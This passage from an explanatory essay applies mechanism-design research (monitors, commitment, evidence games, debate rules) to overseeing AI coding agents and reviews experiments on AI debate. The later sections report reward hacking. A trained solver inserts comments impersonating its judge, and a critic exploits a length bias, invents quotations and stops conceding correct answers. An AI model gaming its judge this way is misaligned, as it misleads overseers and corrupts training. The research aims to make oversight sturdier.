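So far the delegate has mostly given advice and left the decision to the manager. But coding agents also change files and may release the new version themselves, and a rival's objection is of limited use if it comes after the payments have failed.

With a bias of 0.1, the delegate's best advice left the manager with an expected loss of 0.031. If she instead lets it choose the release share, it picks θ + 0.1 and her loss is only 0.01. Ambrus and Lu credit Dessein with the general result that a principal with one slightly biased expert does better to hand over the decision. Ambrus and Lu's own results imply that she can do better still by keeping the decision and consulting two imperfectly informed experts, if the range of states is large enough.

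An agent that acts can also say one thing and then do another, so the principal has to secure both honest reports and obedient actions, as Bergemann and colleagues emphasize. In one of their models, she relies on a monitor that knows much less than the rivals described above. It never sees θ and can't do the delegate's work. It observes only the delegate's bias b, perhaps by reading the reasoning the delegate writes before it acts. The monitor has its own bias, w, so it wants the action to be θ + w.

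The principal can give the monitor one of three powers. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the delegate's bias is 0.3, and the monitor has no bias.

1. **Approval.** The monitor either lets the delegate act freely or imposes a release share of 0.5. Approval would cost the manager 0.09 and the default costs 0.083, so the monitor rejects, and the delegate's knowledge goes to waste.
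2. **Permitted actions.** The monitor decides which release shares the delegate may choose. Its best choice is a cap of 0.7, which cuts the manager's loss to 0.054.
3. **Rewards.** The monitor adds a penalty of 0.6 times the release share to the delegate's payoff. This exactly cancels the bias, so the delegate chooses θ and the manager loses nothing.

More power is better for the monitor, but not always for the manager, because a biased monitor uses it to get what it wants.

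| Delegate's bias | Monitor's bias | Loss with approval | Loss with permitted actions | Loss with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.054 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.010 |

In the last row, the delegate would have done the right thing if left alone, but a monitor that controls rewards leads it to do something else. Suppose the manager knows that the monitor's bias is 0.1 but not whether the delegate's is 0.3 or 0. If the chance that the delegate is biased is below about 9%, she should allow only approval. If the chance is between 9% and 12%, she should let the monitor restrict actions, and if it is higher, she should let the monitor set rewards.

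Bergemann and colleagues also find a scheme that reduces the manager's loss to zero even if she knows neither bias, as long as she knows a limit on the monitor's. She writes a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the delegate might have, and the monitor picks one. Each schedule cancels the bias it was written for. Each also offers a large reward for either of two extreme actions, set so that the delegate takes one of them only if the monitor picked the wrong schedule. A monitor that wants a slightly wider release could get it by understating the delegate's bias, but the delegate would then sometimes take an extreme action, which is far worse for the monitor, so the monitor tells the truth.

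The manager probably could not use this for a release. In the example that Bergemann and colleagues plot, the extreme actions are 1.8 and −0.8, which would mean releasing to 180% and −80% of customers. Actions that extreme may exist for other tasks, but she would have to be willing to let the delegate take them.

The scheme also depends on the monitor knowing the delegate's bias exactly. Suppose an honest monitor thinks the bias is 0.2 when it is really 0.3. Under the simple reward, the delegate releases to a share of customers that is 0.1 too high, and the manager loses 0.01. Under the menu, the delegate overshoots by the same amount when θ is below 0.9, but takes the extreme action of 1.8 whenever θ is higher. The manager's expected loss is then about 0.081, almost as bad as fixing the release share at 0.5. If an unbiased monitor can only estimate the delegate's bias from the delegate's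 written reasoning, the manager should choose the simple reward.

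## Commitment: fixing in advance how the verdict will be reached

Some of the schemes described so far work only if the manager later does something against her own interest. The monitor's menu, for example, works only if she would let the delegate take an extreme action. Many models assume that she can commit to this, which is often their least realistic assumption and sometimes an unnecessary one.

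### A threat she would rather not carry out

Suppose every version of the payment service is safe for at least 20% of customers. The delegate has a bias of 0.1, the rival has a bias of −0.1, and they report separately. The manager announces that she will reject the version, releasing it to nobody, whenever the two reports differ.

As in the earlier example with separate reports, neither agent can then gain by lying, so both tell the truth and the manager never has to reject anything.

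Suppose she then hears reports of 0.5 and 0.6. If either is right, she loses at least 0.25 by rejecting the version but only 0.0025 by releasing it to 55% of customers. No belief about θ could make rejection her best choice, because even the worst version is safe for some customers, so she will probably relent. But if the agents expect her to average their reports instead, the threat of rejection no longer deters them, and each can get exactly what it wants when the other is honest. When θ is 0.5, if the rival honestly reports 0.5, the delegate can report 0.7 and get 0.6. If the delegate honestly reports 0.5, the rival can report 0.3 and get 0.4.

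Honest mistakes make the threat even harder to keep, because she would regularly have to reject good versions when nobody had lied.

Commitment matters here because she has announced a response that she would not choose when the time came to act. If she would choose it anyway, announcing it can at most tell the agents what to expect, although that can help a lot.

### Rules for a short debate

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study how a listener with little time should interpret a debate. Five independent facts bear on the decision. Each supports one side, and the right verdict is the one that at least three support. Both debaters know all five facts, but each can reveal only facts that support its own side, and neither can lie.

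Suppose the manager should release the new version if at least three of its five parts work. She has time to look at only two parts. There are 32 possible combinations of working and broken parts, and Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of them lead to the wrong verdict under the best rule for each format. (A combination that leads to the wrong verdict half the time counts as half a mistake.)

| Format | Fewest mistakes out of 32 |
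|---|---|
| The delegate alone shows two working parts | 4 |
| Both agents show one part at the same time | 5 |
| The delegate shows one part, then the rival answers | 3 |

If the delegate speaks alone and she accepts any two working parts, she makes ten mistakes, one for each version with exactly two working parts. She does better if she requires both parts to come from the same group, either {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}. Any version with three working parts has such a pair, but only four of the ten bad versions do.

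When the rival can answer, this rule makes only three mistakes:

| Delegate shows that this part works | Rival wins only by showing a fault in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose only parts 1, 2 and 4 work. The delegate shows part 1. The rival can show a fault in part 3 or part 5, but neither counts as an answer to part 1, so the manager rightly releases the version. The rule gives the wrong verdict when only parts 1 and 2 work, when only 3 and 4 work, and when only 1, 3 and 5 work.

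A fault in part 3 doesn't answer part 1, even though all five parts matter equally, because the rival would have shown a fault in part 2 if there were one. Any other answer amounts to admitting that part 2 works. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains some pair of facts like this, where neither answers the other.

People seem to interpret arguments in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students which of four capitals where education had improved they would cite to counter evidence that it had got worse in Bangkok. Half of the 38 students picked Manila, the closest. In another question, 69% of 58 students thought that a report about Wednesday was a better reply to a report about Tuesday than a report about Thursday was.

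The manager doesn't need to commit to the best rule in advance. If the delegate shows part 1 and the rival answers with part 3, she can infer that parts 1 and 2 work, so there is a 75% chance that at least three parts do. If the rival answers with part 2, the chance is only 20%. In both cases, she would want to do what the rule requires anyway.

But the same debate has another equilibrium, in which the delegate shows the first part that works, the rival shows the next one that doesn't, and the manager draws conclusions from the parts they skip. Nobody gains by departing from this either, and it leads to seven mistakes. By publishing the better rule, the manager tells the agents which equilibrium to play.

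The manager could do better still by letting the delegate make claims it doesn't prove. The delegate names three parts that work, and the rival wins if it shows that one of them doesn't. The verdict is then never wrong, and the manager has to check at most one part.

Glazer and Rubinstein later studied a single speaker in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004). According to Dekel's *On Evidence in Games and Mechanism Design* (2016), the principal in their model can check either of two facts for free but not both, and her best rule may require her to randomize.

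A simple case shows why the manager may not need commitment here either. Suppose a version has independent reliability and security scores, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. She wants to release it if the scores add up to at least 1, but she can check only one, and the delegate chooses which. The best fixed cut-off for the score she checks is 2/3, which gives the wrong verdict for one version in six.

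Suppose the delegate always shows the higher score, s. The other score is then equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to s, so the chance that the two add up to at least 1 is (2s − 1)/s when s is above a half. This chance is 50% at s = 2/3. If mistakes in either direction are equally bad, she would choose the same cut-off, 2/3, even without committing to it in advance.

### When a promise adds nothing

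*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) identifies a large class of problems in which commitment brings no benefit. Its main example is a dean setting a professor's salary, but the same numbers work for a release.

Suppose half of all versions have no log, and on average the manager should release these to 60% of customers. A quarter have a good log and should go to 90%, and a quarter have a bad log and should go to 30%. The delegate always wants a wider release. It can withhold a log but can't fake one.

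Without commitment, the delegate shows good logs and hides bad ones. When the manager sees no log, she releases to 50%, the average for all the versions that reach her without one. Her best policy with commitment is the same. To get the delegate to show a bad log, she would have to promise at least as wide a release after a bad log as after no log. But she wants to release versions with bad logs less widely, so she could use the information only by breaking the promise.

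Hart and colleagues apply this reasoning to courts that forbid juries from holding a defendant's silence against them. In their model, such a rule can't help the court reach better judgments. Similarly, the manager gains nothing by promising to ignore a missing log.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extend the result to several agents. In their basic example, a principal has a single good to give away, every agent wants it, and each may have evidence about how valuable the good would be if that agent received it. The principal can do as well without commitment as with it, and she gains nothing by randomizing. In the equilibrium they construct, each agent's strategy is best whatever the others know or do.

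Suppose two coding agents each write a version, each equally likely to earn any grade from 1 to 5, and the manager can release only one. Agent A's server fails to produce a grade 20% of the time, and agent B's fails 50% of the time. As before, if A shows no grade, the manager expects its version to have a grade of 2.08 on average. Silence from B is less suspicious, so she expects 2.57. She therefore releases B's version unless A proves a grade of at least 3, in which case she releases the version with the higher proven grade. Given her beliefs, she would do this without any promise.

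### Do these assumptions fit AI oversight?

Hart and colleagues give counterexamples showing that their result can fail if any one of its main assumptions does. Ben-Porath and colleagues need some further assumptions for several agents. These are the ones that seem most likely to matter for AI:

| Assumption | Does it hold for AI agents? |
|---|---|
| What the agent wants doesn't depend on what it knows (Ben-Porath and colleagues allow some exceptions) | Plausible if the agent only wants a wide release, but not if it also wants to avoid failures |
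| The agent can show all its evidence | No, if the manager has time for 20 test results out of 1,000 |
| The agent shows everything when it has nothing to gain by hiding it | A developer could encourage this with a small reward for disclosure |
| What one agent knows is unrelated to what the others know | Plausible for agents with separate versions, but not for a delegate and a rival that examine the same one |

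The last assumption rules out most debates, where the rival is useful because it knows about the delegate's work. These theorems therefore fit a manager choosing between competing versions much better than one judging a dispute about a single version. Dekel suggests that an agent might be unable to present all its evidence because attention is limited, which is also why the manager wanted a rival.

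Hart and colleagues' counterexample to the first assumption shows how commitment can help. Suppose half of all versions have no log and should go to 60% of customers, and the other half have a bad log and should go to 30%. A delegate with no log wants the widest possible release. A delegate with a bad log wants 50%, perhaps because it will have to fix whatever breaks. Without commitment, the delegate with a bad log hides it, and the manager releases every version to 45% of customers, which is always 15 points from the right share.

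She could instead promise 30% after a bad log and 75% after no log. A delegate with a bad log now shows it, because 30% is closer to 50% than 75% is. The manager is right about those versions and 15 points too high only on the others. But when the delegate shows no log, she knows the version should go to 60%, and her promise still requires her to release it to 75%.

Commitment may also help when the agent dislikes hiding things. In *Evidence Games*, which shares its main title with the paper by Hart and colleagues, Osun and Ozbay (2021) tested a simple evidence game in the laboratory and found that commitment did improve outcomes. They attribute this to aversion to lying. Some people will share unfavorable evidence even if it lowers their reward, and a principal who can commit can design rewards around that.

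In the earlier example of versions with good, bad and missing logs, suppose the delegate dislikes hiding a bad log as much as losing 10 points of the release. Without commitment, it still hides the log, because showing it would cut the release from 50% to 30%. With commitment, the manager can promise to release about 53% after no log and 43% after a bad one, which is just enough to get the delegate to show the log. Her average squared error, in percentage points, falls from 150 to about 67.

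This could matter for language models, since the ones Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested revealed nearly everything even when they had a reason not to. But the manager would have to keep the promise. Once the delegate has shown her a bad log, she will want to cut the release from 43% to 30%, and if she does, any agent that learns of it will probably confess less often.

### Announcing which arguments will win

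*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies a principal who announces in advance a rule that gives each agent's chance of winning for every pair of arguments. The agents can make only arguments that the facts allow, and each cares only about winning.

In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage usually went with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 increases, 32 support one side and 8 the other, but she doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists, one on each side, know all the cases. She has time to verify four cases from each, and both can supply four, so she learns nothing when they do.

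She can learn a lot from which four they choose if she first publishes a random ranking of all the sets of four that either economist could cite. The economist who cites the higher-ranked set wins. The side with 32 cases can make 35,960 different sets of four, and the side with eight can make only 70. The best-ranked set is equally likely to be any of these 36,030, so the wrong side wins with probability

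70/36,030, or about 0.2%.

If each economist cited only one case, the wrong side would win 20% of the time, compared with 5.3% for two cases and 1.1% for three. Larger sets magnify the advantage of having more cases to choose from, even though the politician's ranking has nothing to do with the minimum wage. Heckett and Conitzer point out that the politician could even favor countries with seven letters in their names.

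She has to publish the ranking before the economists choose their cases. If she drew it up afterwards, each side's set would be equally likely to rank higher, and she would be wrong half the time. She also has to stick to it. If a vivid case from the lower-ranked set sways her, both economists will look for vivid cases next time, and she will learn little from the ranking about who had more cases to choose from.

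The release manager would need to adapt this method. The number of historical wage increases is fixed, but a coding agent can write as many trivial passing tests as it likes, so she would have to set the list of tests in advance. The method also measures only how much evidence each side has, even though a single lost refund may matter more than 10,000 successful payments.

#### How small the error can get

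If the right side has m possible arguments and the wrong side has n, a random ranking lets the wrong side win with probability n/(m + n). This works even if neither agent knows what the other could say. Heckett and Conitzer also construct a case in which no rule can get the error below n/(2m), so without such knowledge the principal can't do much better in general.

If the agents do know each other's options, she can use another rule. She marks a small random share of the possible arguments, about 0.45% in the minimum-wage example, and a marked argument always beats an unmarked one. For each pair of marked arguments, she picks the winner at random in advance and publishes the results. The right side will have about 160 marked arguments on average, while the wrong side will usually have none. If the wrong side does have one, the right side can almost certainly find a marked argument that beats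 it.

The probability of a wrong verdict is then at most 0.0035%, less than a fiftieth of the probability with a random ranking. As the right side's advantage grows, this probability falls faster than 1 divided by any power of m/n. But the right side has to know which sets its opponent could cite. This is another reason to give the rival access to the delegate's evidence.

More evidence can hurt an agent that doesn't know what its opponent has. Suppose there are three possible arguments, which beat each other as in rock, paper, scissors. If the wrong side has one and the right side has only the one that beats it, the right side always wins. If the right side has all three instead, it can no longer work out which one its opponent has, and Heckett and Conitzer show that under any rule it loses at least a sixth of the time.

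They also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given debate has a perfect rule, one under which the right side always wins. A computer can quickly work out how often a proposed rule fails, but probably no efficient method can always tell whether a perfect rule exists. A manager who can tolerate a small error can often avoid this problem by using the random rules above, which don't require searching for a perfect rule.

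Publishing the rule can also be impractical. In the minimum-wage example, a full table of winners would have about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. For a random ranking, she could instead publish a formula that turns any set of cases into an unpredictable number.

Heckett and Conitzer leave open what happens when the principal can't enforce every rule. In a debate with several turns, for example, she sees how the rival answered the delegate's actual argument, but not how it would have answered a different one, so she can't base a reward on the second answer. She might be able to do so with AI agents, by restarting saved copies from an earlier point in the debate.

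### Scoring agents on each other's reports

Bergemann and colleagues use commitment to get agents to reveal what they want. The principal promises each agent a reward that depends on how well its report predicts the other agent's report. She calculates the reward with a proper score, which is highest on average when the forecast matches the forecaster's beliefs. One such score is twice the probability the agent gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities.

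Suppose the delegate is either neutral or eager, meaning that it wants too wide a release. An eager delegate is certain that the rival will report being eager, while a neutral one thinks the chance of that report is 2/3. The manager, who knows this, asks the delegate which type it is and scores the forecast implied by its answer against the rival's report.

| Delegate's true type | Expected score if honest | Expected score if it lies |
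|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| Eager | 1 | 7/9 |

Both types lose 2/9 by lying. If an eager delegate would gain 10 by pretending to be neutral, the manager must multiply the scores by more than 45 to keep it honest. Once she knows what each agent wants, she can set a further reward that cancels its bias. Bergemann and colleagues show that she can bring about any outcome this way if different types of agent have different beliefs about the others and rewards are free and unlimited.

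The closer the two types' beliefs are, the larger the rewards must be. If the beliefs differed by only one percentage point, lying would lower the expected score by 0.0002 instead of 2/9, and she would have to multiply the scores by more than 50,000. If both types had the same belief, no multiple would be enough. A developer can write any number into a training program, but a larger number may not influence the model more, since many training methods rescale rewards.

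The manager also has to know what each type believes. Suppose an eager delegate is really only 75% sure that the rival will report being eager. It then expects a score of 0.50 if it is honest and 0.61 if it says it is neutral, so the scheme rewards lying, and larger rewards increase the incentive to lie.

The scores also rely on the rival being honest. If the rival always says it is eager, even a neutral delegate can score 1 by saying the same, compared with 5/9 when both agents are honest. Two agents trained on these scores might therefore learn to give the same answer every time. Bergemann and colleagues present the scheme as a benchmark and suggest it might motivate other schemes that depend less on the fine details of beliefs.

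### Training rewards, published rules and human overrides

A developer can commit most firmly during training, because a program calculates the reward and applies it to thousands of debates, so no one is tempted to relent. But the reward still depends on the judges' verdicts. If the developer tells human judges that an unanswered objection should always win, but the judges often excuse the failure to answer, the agents will learn that they can often leave objections unanswered without losing.

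After training, the manager can relent without immediately changing how the agents behave, because their habits come from past verdicts. The delay lasts only until the agents can read about her decisions or the developer trains a new model on those decisions.

A published rule for deployment is a weaker commitment, since the company can change it. The manager can make the rule more credible by building it into the release system. For example, the system could block any version with an open objection unless a second person signs an exception. An agent with access to the records could then see how often people make exceptions.

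A manager who is free to overrule any verdict hasn't committed to a decision. She may have good reason to keep this freedom, since no rule covers every case and a mistaken rule could do a lot of damage. She can partly make up for the lack of commitment by separating the agents' rewards from her decision, so that the rival earns credit for a sound objection even if she releases the version anyway. This works only if the agent cares about its reward rather than the release itself.

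The debate proposals differ in how much they fix in advance:

| Proposal | What it fixes | What it leaves to human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it | A training reward that follows the verdict | Who wins |
| Doubly-efficient debate | A training reward with exact rules for winning, and a rule for using the trained agents: accept the answer unless the rival objects | The answers to one small question |
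| Prover-estimator debate | A formula for the training reward | Whether the last disputed part is true |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Exact rules for winning, including a limit on sensitivity | The answer to one small question |
| Heckett and Conitzer's debates | An announced rule for every pair of arguments | Nothing, once someone has verified the arguments |
| Elasky and colleagues' experiments | Only the format of the debate | The whole verdict |

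None of these is a human who hears the agents out and can then overrule the result, although a company would probably use them that way. This difference matters most for rules that sometimes reject good work. Li and colleagues' protocol, for example, rejects the claim that rests on 50 sound papers out of 99. A manager who reads a few of them and finds nothing wrong will be tempted to accept the claim. If her verdicts then feed into training, the delegate will learn that fragile arguments get accepted.

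Under strict commitment the judge never changes, so agents trained against it for a long time may learn to exploit its weaknesses.

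## The judge: what the person or model deciding must be able to do

A perfect judge would start with the right probabilities, revise them correctly after each new piece of evidence, and give the verdict that the final probabilities support. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats this as an ideal that real judges depart from. No person or model comes close to it, but most schemes for using rival agents need only some of these abilities.

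| Ability | Example for the release manager | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what each agent wants | She knows that the delegate gains from a wide release | Battaglini's method, the lower-report rule |
| Drawing conclusions from silence | She suspects the worst when the delegate shows no log | Unraveling, Shin's burden of proof |
| Checking a small claim correctly | She can tell whether a request covers one country or several | Protocols that break up large claims |
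| Ignoring irrelevant features | Length, jargon and confident wording don't sway her | Debates in which she gives the whole verdict |

A rival can make up for some of the abilities a judge lacks. Khan and colleagues note in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that a judge who hears no contrary evidence from a lone consultant can't easily tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it. Milgrom and Roberts showed that even a judge who draws no inference from silence can learn the truth if the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed.

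The judge's ability to weigh arguments sensibly is harder to replace. In the debates Irving and colleagues had in mind, a debater should lose as soon as its opponent exposes one misleading argument, however good its other arguments are, but they worried that judges wouldn't follow this rule. If the rival shows that the delegate misreported a test, the manager may still believe the delegate's more moving point about small shops that urgently need the fix. She may not even be able to tell whether the delegate lied, as Michael and colleagues note. A debater could also use bribes or threats, which work as long as the judge believes them, even if the debater could never carry them out.

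### Why a naive jury can be right

Even a jury that misreads the evidence and starts out biased can reach the right verdict. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) shows this in a model of a civil trial. The jury has prior beliefs that favor one side, and it treats the evidence as a random sample even though each side presents only what helps its case. It still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

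The result depends on evidence for the truth being easier to find than evidence against it. Suppose the new version of the payment service passes 80% of all the tests anyone could run, and every test takes the same effort. The delegate shows the manager only passes, and the rival shows her only failures. On average, the delegate has to run 1.25 tests to find a pass, while the rival needs 5 to find a failure. Each stops when one more result would change the manager's estimate too little to justify the effort of finding it.

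If either agent would run up to 500 tests to move the manager's estimate from 0% to 100%, they stop at 64 passes and 16 failures. She naively counts 64 passes out of 80 and concludes, correctly, that the version passes 80% of tests.

Suppose she distrusts new versions and starts as though she had already seen 10 failures. The rival then gains less from showing her more failures, so it shows only 6. The delegate still shows 64 passes, and her estimate is still 80%. But if she starts as though she had seen 30, the rival does best to show nothing, and her estimate falls to about 73%. The rival can correct her bias by showing fewer failures only while it has some left to hold back, so both sides have to be producing evidence.

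The two agents also have to be evenly matched. If each test costs the rival twice as much, or the rival has half as much at stake, the manager's estimate in this example rises to 89%. A developer who gives the rival slower or more restricted access to the test server may therefore mislead a naive manager, even if no one hides a result she expected to see.

Test results are also a favorable case because nobody can fake them. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) studies two sides that offer competing interpretations of the same evidence. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but brings a larger gain if it does. When the court can't perfectly tell which interpretation fits the evidence better, its decisions favor the side with the less likely, more extreme interpretation. This bias disappears as the court gets better at comparing the two, or as the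 evidence grows. A manager who can count test results but can't judge explanations would therefore be safer asking the agents for test results.

### Competing experts in the laboratory

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested what people do when the experts can say anything. Their 324 participants were given mathematics problems from the SAT, a US college entrance test, and had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to each one. They gained 50 cents for each right answer and lost 50 cents for each wrong one.

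Before each problem, two participants acted as experts. They saw the right answer and told the others which answer to choose. One expert gained 50 cents for each listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each one who didn't. The other expert had the opposite payoffs. Everyone knew the payoffs, but the listeners didn't know which expert had which.

In theory, the listeners should have ignored both experts. The table shows how much more likely they were to answer correctly than people who worked alone, in several versions of the experiment.

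| What the experts faced | Increase in the chance of a right answer, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 14 (margin of error just includes zero) |
| A 50% chance that the experimenter corrects false statements | 23 |
| The same, plus a $1 fine if caught | 46 |
| A $1 fine for every lie | 51 |
| A $15 fine for every lie | 56 |
| An exchange of reasons, with no fines or checks | 44 |

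With no fines, checks or reasons, the benefit came from cases where both experts named the right answer, which raised the listeners' chance of choosing it by 37 percentage points. The listeners apparently assumed that experts who agreed were telling the truth. This was nearly always correct, since both experts lied in only two cases. But the assumption was useful only because experts with a reason to mislead sometimes told the truth anyway. An AI agent that had learned from thousands of verdicts probably wouldn't tell the truth in that situation.

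The exchange of reasons is closer to an AI debate. Each expert could give up to three reasons, either their own or from a list that included bad ones, and could respond to the other's. The expert who gained from wrong answers now lied every time, yet the listeners did far better than people working alone. Presumably many of them could follow a correct piece of algebra even if they wouldn't have found it in a minute, which is the ability debate depends on.

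*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) compares how much weaker and stronger judges benefit from experts, splitting participants at the median SAT mathematics score. Working alone, the higher-scoring half earned an estimated 16 cents per problem and the lower-scoring half earned 9. When the experts only named an answer, the figures were 19 and 7 cents. With a free exchange of reasons, the figures were 34 and 27 cents.

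The safer conclusion is that exchanging reasons helped both groups a great deal but didn't close the gap between easy and hard problems. That is less encouraging, since the manager would most want a rival's help with hard ones. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that the gap did close, because the last difference is not statistically significant. But that difference is 7 cents, the same as for people working alone, and only the uncertainty around it is larger.

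Disagreement between experts can also make people distrust all of them. *Expert Evidence*, a summary of research on jurors, describes studies in which one expert criticized another's flawed methods. Jurors seemed to become more skeptical of expert evidence in general, but no better at telling good methods from bad ones. They appeared to think the experts were saying what they were paid to say. A manager who reacts like this will block both good and bad versions whenever the rival objects.

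### Judges who already have an opinion

A real judge often has an opinion before the debate starts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied such judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. For their experiment, they wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair concerned US policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

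Each participant chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and neither had a text that the participant couldn't see.

The full study covered 507 people in five groups. In the group that judged an ordinary debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain, but the judges became more confident.

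The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because that group started below 50%. Guessing at random the second time would have raised its accuracy to 50% on average, about half of the increase. The group also had only about 90 people, judging by the percentages, so luck could explain much of the rest. However, people who read a debate before discussing it with others improved from 52.0% to 63.0%, which random guessing can't explain. That increase wasn't significant on its own, but the two increases together make it likely that the debates helped.

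The judges' confidence after the debate also helped predict whether they were right. Across these two groups, about 61% of all judges were right, compared with 74% of those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A manager could act on confident verdicts and send the others back for more work. If she set the bar at 85, she would have to send back most verdicts, since only 28% of judges reported confidence that high.

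Models judging the same debates gave mixed results:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these models had probably learned the facts in training, so a debate gave them little new information and might have confused them.

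Carro and colleagues also instructed some model judges to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. We can't tell how well this imitates a model that is really mistaken. The prompt told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if they heard strong reasons, and some may have followed the first instruction more closely.

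### How far rhetoric can shift a verdict

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, kept the evidence fixed and changed how one side argued. They had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways, by making them longer, filling them with jargon, adding logical fallacies, or using early information to anchor the judge's view. Half of the rewritten arguments accused the real culprit, and half accused an innocent suspect.

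Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit. On average, the rewriting shifted their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The largest was for longer arguments, which also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of that shift may have been legitimate.

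Liu and colleagues first tried each rewritten debate on six model judges and kept it only if it moved at least one of them towards the rewritten side and none of them away. Untested rhetoric might have less effect. Rhetoric from a debater in training might have more, because the debater can test it on the actual judge many thousands of times.

Participants who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. Noticing manipulation may protect people from it. But Liu and colleagues asked about manipulation only after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it.

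Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story always used the same order, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may just have been easier. The two figures average about 52%, barely better than chance. Judges who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations.

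This is consistent with the results from Carro and colleagues. They compared judges' answers before and after a debate, whereas Liu and colleagues compared one kind of debate with another. Liu and colleagues also gave the rhetorical advantage to the right side as often as to the wrong one, so that advantage would have had little effect on average accuracy.

If judges are right 58% of the time after an ordinary debate, a shift of 8.6 points would raise that to about 67% when the honest debater has the better rhetoric and lower it to about 49% when the dishonest one does. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different tasks. Debate can therefore help judges on average and still leave them open to manipulation. The worry is that dishonest debaters will have the better rhetoric more often, because they need it more than debaters with the right answer, who can often win by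 showing good evidence.

### What happens when agents train against the judge

Both of these experiments used only prompts to instruct the debaters how to argue. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained debaters to win in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts provide the reward for training another.

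In one experiment, a model of roughly the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout training and judged whether each answer was right without seeing the correct one. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the share that rejected it.

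Without a critic, the solver soon learned to hack the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. A solver rewarded using the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that solver and the one without a critic. Staying near the peak probably matters more than raising it, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training. With debate,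 accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why it didn't keep rising towards 77.3%.

The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early experiments without word limits, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also prevented longer explanations of subtle errors that might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the developer restricts the players in some way.

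The word limits didn't make the critic honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Instead, it pointed out skipped steps or called the problem ambiguous. A manager therefore can't rely on a rival to say when it finds nothing wrong, since rewarding it for winning can train it not to.

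A separate test suggests that the judge also limited the critic's performance. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train it as a judge, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the weaker judge of the truth. A rival can detect that the delegate is wrong and still be unable to persuade the manager.

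They also tried a weakened judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. With this judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver respond to the critique restored the solver's accuracy to nearly its level with the normal judge, although the solver also started using bold type and capital letters. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals between untrained debaters, so rebuttals may help mainly during training and with weak judges.

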